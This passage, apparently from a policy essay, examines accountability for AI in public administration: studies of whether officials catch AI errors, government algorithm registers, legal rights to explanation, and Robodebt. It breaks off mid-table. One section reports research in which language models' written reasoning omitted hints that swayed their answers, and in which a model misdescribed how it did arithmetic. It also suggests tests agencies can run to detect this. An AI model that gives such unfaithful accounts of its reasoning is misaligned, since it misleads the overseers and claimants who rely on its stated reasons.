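The general argument is too broad. A search engine also influences everyone who uses it, and if any influence were enough, almost every AI tool in government would be high-impact. The argument about the tower is stronger. An agent who reaches the spot can see whether he has found a person or a cow, so an arrest may well rest on his own judgment. But he would not have gone there without the alert, and it is hard to name another basis for sending him. The memorandum's wording, "a principal basis", also supports Froude, because a decision can have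 more than one such basis and the alert can be one alongside the agent's judgment. The department currently decides the matter itself, but an outside reviewer could settle some of these disputes by comparing where agents go with and without the tool.

### Blame that nobody receives

Institutions can spread blame so widely that no one feels it. Santoro imagines a city that uses one AI platform to coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets. Over time, investment moves to neighbourhoods that already do well. Police patrols concentrate where past records show the most incidents, so they record even more there. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain how the system settled the trade-offs. Telling residents only that "the city" is responsible does not tell them who should have acted differently.

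Punishing an institution is also awkward. A fine on a benefits agency comes out of public money and may leave less for claimants. The director who bought the system may have moved to another job.

The best reply is to attach each choice to a named post and keep records of who had what information. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on emergency technology, describes responsibility that several people share but others can still trace. Its example is a log that records both an operator's decision and what she could see when she approved it. With such a log, a manager cannot easily blame an official who had only a red mark and six minutes, nor can an official easily blame the system if she had the whole file open and ignored an obvious mistake. A forum can then choose consequences that do not harm claimants, such as suspending the system or removing the director.

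### Institutions that assess themselves

The agency that writes the assessment usually wants the system, has often already paid for a pilot, and knows more about it than anyone who might object. The Homeland Security dispute shows how much can depend on one favourable classification. Green therefore proposes outside approval. Bovens and Zouridis similarly proposed in 2002 that parliament should check how agencies translate statutes into software, perhaps with the audit office's help.

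Outside approval works only if the outsiders have independent information. Councillors who receive only the department's own report will probably approve most of what they see. A majority may also be content with a system that mainly burdens a minority, which is why Green wants some uses banned whatever voters think. Courts would have to enforce those bans.

Green's tests assume a system with a fixed purpose that stays the same long enough to examine. This assumption has become harder to meet since he wrote. A supplier may now replace the language model behind a product several times a year, and officials may use a general chatbot for tasks that nobody listed. An agency could respond by repeating a short test, like the one with 200 claims, after every significant update. For a chatbot, it would first have to decide which uses to allow. Testing costs money, but an agency that cannot afford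 to test a system on claimants' files has little basis for saying that it controls the system.

### Nobody to persuade

A claimant with an unusual case may find that nobody will listen to her, even though the institution answers to parliament, auditors and courts. Dutch speeding fines are an example. Under the old system, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might get a lower fine. The new law did not permit this. At first, the agency that collected the fines did not even print its telephone number on them.

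Bovens and Zouridis call this "digital rigidity" and regard it as a new kind of arbitrariness, because the system treats people alike even when their circumstances differ. They accept that a modern welfare state cannot justify every decision in person. Their remedies include hardship clauses, which let an office depart from the rules when following them would be plainly unjust, and a guarantee that a member of staff will assess someone's situation on request.

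Green gives a reason to doubt remedies of this kind. People who have already been harmed must ask for them, and they may not know that they can, or may be too ill or busy. An agency could reduce the problem by contacting claimants before it stops their payments and giving them the name of an official who can make an exception. That official would need the same discretion that administrative lawyers want every reviewer to have, but in far fewer cases.

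Giving claimants someone to persuade also brings back some of the old risks. The Dutch student who arrived by car lost his grant because an official looked at him as an individual. An agency that restores this kind of judgment for hard cases would therefore have to record and compare the exceptions, to find out whether some people are much better than others at getting them.

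## Can officials check what the system recommends?

Even when a claimant reaches an official who can make an exception, that official still has to notice what the system got wrong. The evidence, including several newer studies, is more mixed than Green's 2022 conclusion that people are generally bad at this. It suggests that officials catch errors when they have relevant information that the system lacks, but otherwise do little better than guess when to trust it.

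### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can do that only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A reject button does not give her this power if a manager reinstates every recommendation she rejects.
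- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the case and the system to see that something is going wrong and what would prevent it.
- Self-control: she can decide what to do and then do it. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can work so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use her position to overrule fair decisions.

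Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. If a reviewer lacks one of them, the office has neither a working check nor someone it can fairly blame. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the context.

In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers that adopted the same conditions. They suggest measuring oversight by whether people detect and override wrong outputs. An agency must also count how often its officials override correct outputs, because an official who rejects every output will catch every error.

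Psychologists use "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, and "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to ignore its advice after seeing that it can be wrong. The same official may show both, accepting a bad recommendation and later rejecting a good one.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The most informative recent experiment is *LLMs in social services* (2026), by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide their claims. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP food benefits. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggested answer to each question, which they believed came from a chatbot. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct.

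The caseworkers who worked alone got 49% of the answers right. Those with the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, scored 57%. Caseworkers scored 73% with chatbots that were 80% to 93% accurate, and 76% with nearly perfect ones. The advice helped, but the caseworkers with the better chatbots would have scored higher if they had accepted every suggestion.

Gosciak and colleagues looked at 35 questions for which some participants had received a wrong suggestion, to see what effect it had. The table gives the share of correct answers.

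| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong advice lowered caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions, which three quarters of those working alone answered correctly. There were only four such questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but wrong advice lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty.

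The bottom row also shows how well these caseworkers would work as a safeguard. Suppose a chatbot answers 85 of 100 such questions correctly. At the rates in the table, caseworkers would correct about 3 of its 15 mistakes and replace about 23 of its 85 right answers with wrong ones, leaving 65 correct answers. Their review would raise accuracy only if the chatbot were right less than about 41% of the time.

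They had no means of telling good advice from bad. The researchers had asked them not to look anything up, so they could compare a suggestion only with their memory. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. They also did not spend time checking, since the median question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access.

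Whether officials can check recommendations matters for current systems because the best models still make many mistakes about benefits. On a test of 459 SNAP questions by Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, the leading model scored about 77%. An official who relied on it for similar questions would get a wrong answer almost one time in four.

### Judges with a risk score

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in criminal courts, including a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen. Participants who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately whether defendants would offend than those who did not, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm. The advice reduced the number of both black and white defendants whom participants wrongly expected to offend, though it affected high-risk black and white defendants differently.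 In another laboratory study, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

The first randomised trial in a real court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates in predicting new offences did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in such studies that judges rely too much on algorithms. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool even declined over time.

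That conclusion should reassure people who fear that judges will obey a machine, but it does not show that judges can check its recommendations. A judge who follows 70% of recommendations might be rejecting the wrong 30%. Judges may also have good reason to disagree, because the tools are not very good. A review of six pretrial tools found scores from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. One analysis of the trial found that the algorithm on its own wrongly predicted new offences more often than the judges did.

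Some judges know when to disagree with an algorithm. A study of 62 judges found that some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended, while others did worse. Both groups considered information beyond the algorithm's score. The better judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this does little to predict how a defendant will behave.

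### Screeners who had more than the score

The best evidence for having an official review a system's recommendations comes from a mistake in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate reports of child neglect or mistreatment. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on records of earlier welfare cases, crime and health. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation when a report received one of the highest scores.

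The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had returned zero when they should have found a record, so staff had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it. They were doing their ordinary work and did not know about the fault.

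The screeners had heard the caller and could look up the records themselves. If the score was low because the tool had missed a parent's criminal record, they could still find it. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had no comparable information. This probably explains more of the difference between the two results than any difference in care or intelligence.

The finding does not show that staff can make up for a badly broken system, because most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the model should have given, which was itself only an estimate of the risk to the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool did not much change the differences between racial and economic groups.

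AI can also help people find the evidence they need for a check. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided for the creditor because the debtor did not respond. In 4% a major defect should have prevented any judgment, in 10% the court should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that should have been corrected before judgment. They also built an assistant that cites the documents it relies on, and tested it with 66 law students. It reduced the students' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34% on legal requirements that involve long searches through documents.

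These are the best results, not the average, and the students had more time than court staff do. But the audit is a reminder that officials who work without AI also miss a great deal.

### Advice that suits the reviewer

Being able to recognise an error is not enough if the reviewer does not mind it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, in an experiment described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. First, 528 members of the public did sums and played a game that tested whether they would return borrowed money. The professionals then chose between pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending, and earned more if a person they had chosen did well.

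One group chose without AI. Another had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" system that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, warned those with the generic system that it could lead them to discriminate, and showed how much each characteristic counted.

Participants followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while the generic system led participants to favour men instead of women. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

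Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants as averse to algorithms because participants often ignored the advice even when following it would have earned them more. Yet the advice still reversed the direction of gender discrimination, which shows that a recommendation can change who gets the jobs without deciding most cases.

They also conclude that people followed the generic system more often when it shared their preferences. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who studied public-sector decisions, use the term "selective adherence" for following advice when it fits what one already believes. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgment. An official who does this reviews only the recommendations that surprise her, so if she and the system share a prejudice, nobody reviews the cases it affects.

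In interviews after the experiment, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the system. An agency that wants its officials to protect claimants therefore has to tell them so, and must not reward them for pursuing other goals.

### Managers who discourage disagreement

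In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reviews cases in which officials had formal power but could hardly use it. In one case, Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of help. Advisers could change the category, but they had too many clients, too little training and no clear rules on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared questions from higher authorities.

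In Spain, an external audit found that police officers followed VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Officers may agree so often because the system is usually right, because they never check, or because they would have to defend any other assessment. To distinguish these explanations, an auditor would need cases in which the system was known to be wrong, like those in Allegheny County.

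### What makes review better or worse

Agencies that find their officials missing errors usually respond with more time, more training or better explanations. The evidence for these remedies is uneven.

Time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely too much on automated advice, according to earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. But neither the caseworker experiment nor the European one varied how much time people had, so they do not show how much extra time would help.

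Experience offers only limited protection against a system's errors. The Los Angeles caseworkers' years in the job were only weakly related to how well they did. In a study described by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. Training may help more if it includes the system's failures. Both the EDPS and Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had met such failures in training became better at spotting them. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy changed their answers in response to advice less often than the general public did. Their training is one possible reason, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and changing one's answer less often is an improvement only if the advice was bad.

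People can use a system for a long time without learning its weaknesses unless they find out which of its recommendations were wrong. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Airports give security screeners feedback by using software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures. Screeners find out at once whether they spotted them. A benefits office could similarly mix a few flags it knows are wrong into each week's files. Officials would learn only about the kinds of error the office thought to include, but the office would also find out how many of those errors they miss.

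Explanations can make matters worse. In an experiment cited by the EDPS, wrong recommendations made 220 clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants when the recommendations came with simple, easy-to-read explanations. Other research finds that simple explanations help people rely less on bad advice when the task is difficult and they have something to gain from getting it right. The two findings are compatible if the effect of an explanation depends on whether the reader can check it. For example, an official can check "refused because of the hospital letter of 3 May" by reading the letter, but "refused because of low medical need" doesn't identify any evidence to check.

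Another remedy is to have officials form their own view before they see the system's. A score acts as an anchor, drawing attention to facts that agree with it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to partly reduce this effect, although they then like the system less. The figures for the easy SNAP questions suggest that it could help, because most caseworkers knew the answers and many would have noticed a conflict if they had already written theirs down. The EDPS mentions radiology departments where doctors record a judgment first. Adding this step takes up much of the time an agency hoped to save, so it may be practical only for decisions that are hard to reverse.

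### Does accountability make officials more careful?

Much of the case for accountability assumes that people check more carefully when they expect to be questioned about their decisions, and some research supports this. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a similar finding from research on aircraft cockpits. It is less certain that this holds for an official with sixty files a day.

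Accountability can also discourage officials from overriding the system. Sterz and colleagues point out that an official who must file a report for each override may stop overriding if she expects to have trouble explaining herself. Polish managers who feared questions from their superiors created the same incentive. The Allegheny screeners rejected wrong scores despite such a rule, which suggests that it does not always deter officials, but they might have rejected more without it.

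What officials have to account for also matters. An agency can judge an official by outcomes, such as the share of her decisions that survive appeal, or by process, such as which documents she read and why she found them convincing. The European experiment paid people by outcome, and those with AI advice still earned no more than those without. They received no feedback during the task, so they could not learn from their mistakes. Many officials are in the same position, because they hear about a wrongful refusal months later or never. Judging them by process avoids this problem, provided the agency asks the same questions about recommendations they accept as about those they reject, so that agreeing with the system isn't the easiest way to avoid questions.

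### From the laboratory to the office

Most of these experiments are simpler than office work. The SNAP questions had one correct answer among four or five, whereas a real client may give a confused account and bring many documents. Caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. In the European study, a "loan" was worth a few euros, so no one could lose a home over a wrong decision. Government staff who decide SNAP claims have more training on the programme than the caseworkers did, so they might catch more errors.

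Other differences suggest that officials in real offices do worse than participants in experiments. The researchers in Los Angeles selected the clearest chatbot answers, and participants did not have to write their own questions. When the researchers tried a real chatbot, it answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% of a sample that it had to answer in its own words. Errors are also rarer in many offices than in experiments, and the EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when a system seldom fails obviously. An hour-long experiment also cannot show how people behave after a year of use. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of a chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week trial with caseworkers in Los Angeles.

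Field studies avoid these problems, but the right answer is often unknown. A judge who jails a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have offended if released. A benefits office does not know how many of the people it refused were entitled to the money, since many do not appeal. The Allegheny study was possible only because the county discovered the fault, kept the data and let outsiders examine them, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe as uncommon.

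Many public bodies ask their staff to judge AI recommendations without equipping them to do so. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined all the rules and guidelines on AI in New York's courts. They call for careful checks of AI-assisted work and for evidence such as error rates and lists of tasks for which people should not use AI. Williams found that this evidence does not exist. Legal aid programmes have been told to record their own error rates, and judges have to invent their own tests.

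## Does disclosure lead to control?

Campaigners and some governments hope that publishing what agencies know about their AI systems will give people more control. Many agencies hold useful information, although New York's courts cannot publish error rates because nobody has measured them. Publishing information gives people more control only if someone understands it, uses it to question the agency, and has the power to make the agency change something.

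### From information to consequences

In *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, Busuioc (2020) examines how disclosure can lead to control of AI systems that advise officials. Using Bovens's definition, she divides accountability into three phases: information, explanation and consequences. A failure in one phase weakens the next.

Information may be missing because a supplier keeps its model secret. It may also be useless, because the features a neural network picks out can mean nothing even to its engineers, and nobody can follow how thousands of factors interact. Busuioc's main example is COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case. The judge referred to its score when he sentenced the defendant to six years in prison, but neither of them knew how the program had calculated it. Journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS's predictions with who was later arrested and accused it of bias against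 black defendants, without seeing the code.

The company replied by appealing to a different standard of fairness, and researchers found that a risk score could not meet both standards at once. Publishing the code would not have settled which standard a court should use, because that is a political choice. Busuioc objects that computer scientists argued about this choice after courts had adopted the tool. A court would also have to explain how much the score influenced the judge, which the code could not show.

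A defendant who does not know why he received a high score cannot show that it is wrong, so the agency faces no consequences for the error. The agency also does not receive the complaints that would have alerted it to faults.

Busuioc recommends that public bodies make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to see how each factor counts. COMPAS draws on 137 factors, yet researchers have matched its accuracy with models that use two or three. The advice is still good for risk scores, but it is less useful for language models, which Busuioc was not writing about, because no three-factor model can summarise a medical file. An interpretable model also does nothing for the last phase of accountability if a claimant has nowhere to appeal.

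### Seeing a system and governing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a more general argument in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They think that calls for transparency often assume that whoever can see inside a system can understand and govern it, and they describe ten limits to that idea. Several of these matter for government offices:

- Exposure changes behaviour only if the people exposed are vulnerable to it. The data broker industry has so far withstood a great deal of it.
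- An organisation can hide a damaging document by releasing it among thousands of harmless ones.
- Disclosure leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it, which few have the time or skill to do.
- Systems change. Even the complete code, training data and test data describe a system only as it was at one moment.

Like Murray-Rust and colleagues, Ananny and Crawford think the software is only one part of what needs explaining. An investigator should also look at the databases used to produce a fraud score, the staff who read it and the rules they follow.

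These are strong objections to the belief that disclosure is enough, but they do not show that anyone can govern a system without information. Ananny and Crawford accept that investigators may need access to the code. One of their examples suggests a better kind of disclosure. WikiLeaks released a huge database of documents on the war in Afghanistan, whereas Edward Snowden gave files on US surveillance to journalists he trusted and let them decide what the public needed to see. An agency also has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

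Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. An audit office with legal powers is such an audience because it can demand the test results, compare this year's system with last year's and ask managers how staff use the scores. If it can report to a parliament that controls the agency's budget, it does not have to rely on shaming the agency. This answers most of the objections above, though an audit office without technical staff could still miss a document buried among thousands. Public disclosure remains useful because auditors and courts often learn of a problem from journalists or claimants.

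### What public registers contain

The most common form of public disclosure is a register, an online list of the AI systems or algorithms a government uses. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal bodies. Of these systems, 44% were in development and 39% were in use. Outside suppliers had built 38%, and Microsoft supplied 46 systems. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used.

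About 86% of the systems in the register are for government employees, but even these can affect the public. One helps the border agency flag high-risk travellers and goods. It matches names across 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, yet its entry reveals almost nothing about how officers review the matches. A traveller who read the entry could not tell whether a flag only advises the officer or automatically leads to further checks.

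Similar gaps appear throughout the register. Entries rarely describe how staff learn to use a system or recognise its failures. Many mention no risks or limits, even for tasks such as classifying and summarising, where errors are unavoidable. Das and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 303 automated tools that found published government assessments for only 4% of them, although Canada's directive requires departments to publish such assessments.

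Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used to process visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name. The department may have listed it under another name, but an applicant who has read about Chinook and searches for it will find nothing.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". That seems right about the entries. But they studied what departments wrote, not how the systems work, so an entry that doesn't mention training does not prove that officers are untrained. They also argue that the register influences what people regard as AI and whom they hold responsible. This is plausible, but they did not study anyone using the register.

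The Dutch government launched its algorithm register in 2022. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2025), a letter to parliament, the responsible minister reported that the register had grown from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 by September. He saw no need yet for a law making registration compulsory. Departments had promised to list their high-risk AI systems by the end of the year, and he had asked the government's audit service to check whether the entries were accurate and complete.

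A promise about high-risk systems covers only the systems that agencies choose to classify as high-risk. The Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) found that agencies had classified 30 AI systems this way. It warned that they had an incentive to keep the number low, because the EU's AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk systems. In questions published in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, senators understood the court to have found only 5% of high-risk systems in the register. That figure may refer to a larger group, since 5% of 30 is one and a half systems, but in either case most of the systems that should have been in the register were missing.

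The United Kingdom has had a standard template for such records since 2021. After the template became compulsory for central government, Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes open government, counted only 59 records and noted that a mandate alone does not bring immediate action. By 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website. The article also reports that ministries met a target to publish records of all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover tools that had not been identified, or the many public bodies attached to those ministries.

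The number of records is also a poor measure of how much the public has learned. Examples in Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) include a tool that helps inspectors decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit, and the supercomputer behind the weather forecast. A garage owner might want to challenge the inspection tool, but few people will ever need to challenge the supercomputer.

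A complete register would still help people who do not know that software was used in their case. For example, the Home Office does not tell asylum seekers that it uses software to summarise their interviews. To be useful in an appeal, a register entry would also need to include the system's error rate, what officials may do with its output and where to complain.

### Legal rights to an explanation

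A forum can act even when a government withholds information, as a Dutch court did in the case of SyRI. This system combined personal data from several public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Campaign groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI for breaching the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could use them to avoid detection. The court therefore could not check how SyRI worked, or whether it discriminated against people in the poorer neighbourhoods where the authorities used it. People were also not automatically told that SyRI had flagged them.

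The supplier's secrecy in *Loomis* left the defendant unable to test the evidence against him. In the SyRI case, the government lost because it did not disclose enough to show that its interference with people's privacy was justified. Control may depend more on who loses when information is missing than on how much an agency publishes, because an agency that will lose its case if it withholds information has a strong reason to explain itself.

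The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns what people can find out about a decision made about them. A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

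The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In a benefits office, this could mean telling a claimant that her payment would have continued if her employer had reported €200 less. She could then check whether the employer had made a mistake.

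Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that such a company must give the information to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austrian law could not rule out access to trade secrets as a general rule. Transparency International's *Algorithms in public administration* (2021) describes a Californian case in which the court instead let a supplier withhold the code of its DNA software from an expert witness. A man was sentenced to life without parole on the basis of that software.

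The European approach gives the person a short explanation and lets a court or regulator examine the rest, which is the best available answer to suppliers who claim secrecy. But it is slow. In October 2019 an Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain itself, and more than five years later judges were still working out what that order required. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

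Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, whether or not an official reviewed them. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An agency that suspended a benefit would have to say that software flagged the claim, what the official did with the flag and why the payment stopped. The article does not clearly require the agency to explain how the model produced the flag. Other laws can restrict the right to an explanation, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. It is also of doubtful use before December 2027, when the Act's rules for the listed high-risk uses take effect.

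### Is trust the right measure?

Governments often hope that openness will make people trust them. The public administration scholar Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether algorithmic transparency increases trust in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023). In two survey experiments, people read about a refused visa application or a suspicion of welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the decision came with an explanation. Explanations increased trust more than access to the algorithm did, and part of the effect extended to the official who had used the algorithm. In an earlier experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea, he and his colleagues found that government transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust.

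The newer results suggest that an office with a limited budget should spend it on better letters before it publishes code, but they do not show that explanations give people any control. A well-written letter might increase a woman's trust by persuading her to accept a refusal that she could have overturned. Publishing the fact that seven in ten fraud flags are wrong ought to reduce trust in the agency that uses them.

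The British government has used trust as a measure too. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, officials examined in March 2026 how well the country's algorithm records increase public understanding and trust. Understanding is the better goal, and researchers could test it more directly by looking at what people do. They could send different explanations to people who were rightly and wrongly refused, then count the appeals. A good explanation would lead more of the wrongly refused to appeal without having the same effect on those rightly refused.

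### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can describe in plain words why it recommended something, but the reasons it gives may not be a record of how it reached its answer. People can easily assume that they are, which makes language models seem to solve the problem of explanation. The older tools that Busuioc discusses used a second, simpler model to imitate the one being explained, so their explanations were only approximations.

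In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the other cases, the reader saw an argument for the answer that left out the hint.

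In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one.

These models are old, and their percentages should not be applied to the models agencies use today. The method is still useful because an agency can repeat the test on its own system. Suppose a permit applicant's file contains a previous official's note, "probably exaggerating", and the model recommends refusal, citing a hospital letter. If the recommendation changes when the agency removes the note and runs the case again, the note influenced the recommendation, even though the model's explanation left it out. The agency should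 run each version several times, since a model's answers can vary by chance.

Without such a test, the applicant might spend weeks getting a better letter from the hospital, then be refused again because of the note. An auditor looking for discrimination would have a similar problem, because a model influenced by foreign names could output a legitimate-sounding reason for every refusal.

People, like models, sometimes give reasons that did not move them. A prejudiced official may cite a missing document and even believe that it was her reason, so a forum should not rely on anyone's account of their own thinking. Reasons can still justify a decision, because a tribunal can check whether the hospital letter supports the refusal without knowing how the model or the official reached it. But good reasons for one refusal do not mean that the office would have refused someone else with the same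 letter, so agencies need to compare cases as well as write explanations.

### Gaming, privacy and overload

Openness can also do harm. The British government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets agencies withhold information that could endanger safety, hamper law enforcement, damage someone's commercial interests or help people game a process. The Dutch finance ministry's timetable for registration, also in Officiële Bekendmakingen, has a separate category for algorithms covered by exemptions.

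Disclosure can seriously weaken fraud detection by helping people game the system, but the risk depends on what the system measures. If a benefits office reveals that it compares declared wages with employers' records, a claimant can avoid a flag mainly by declaring the right amount. But if it reveals that claims filed after midnight score higher, a dishonest claimant can file during the day instead. The easiest criteria to game are often those with the least bearing on entitlement, and claimants have good reason to object to them. An agency that wants to keep such a criterion secret should therefore have to defend it to an auditor or a judge. Some secrets are easier to justify, such as the exact amount above which a tax office checks an expense.

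Privacy can conflict with checking whether an explanation is true. In the Austrian case, an expert proposed giving the woman a list of the scores that the same method produced in the six months before and after hers. She could then have seen whether the credit agency had treated her consistently, but the list would have been based on other people's data. The Court's solution for trade secrets applies here too, so a judge or data protection authority can examine the list and decide what she may see.

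Overload is harder to solve by choosing a different audience, because auditors can also have too much to read. An agency that records every step an AI agent takes may produce thousands of pages on a single case. An auditor could start with a random sample and the cases that officials or tribunals reversed, then use software to search the rest. She would still need the full records, because an agency that chooses which pages to disclose can leave out embarrassing ones.

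## Who answered when automated decisions went wrong?

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, asked for the legal advice on Robodebt, an automated scheme for raising welfare debts. A senior official withheld it, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Robodebt is one of three cases where findings by inquiries or judges show who could have stopped the harm and who later had to answer for it. The others are the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and South Africa's automated vetting of applicants for a monthly grant.

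### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took a person's income for the whole financial year and spread it evenly across the fortnights. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* explains that the "debt" came from the difference between this average and what the person had reported while receiving benefits.

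Suppose a woman works for the first 13 fortnights of the year and earns A$2,000 in each. She then loses her job, truthfully reports no income for the other 13 fortnights, and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight out of work | What happened | What averaging assumes |
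|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$150 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

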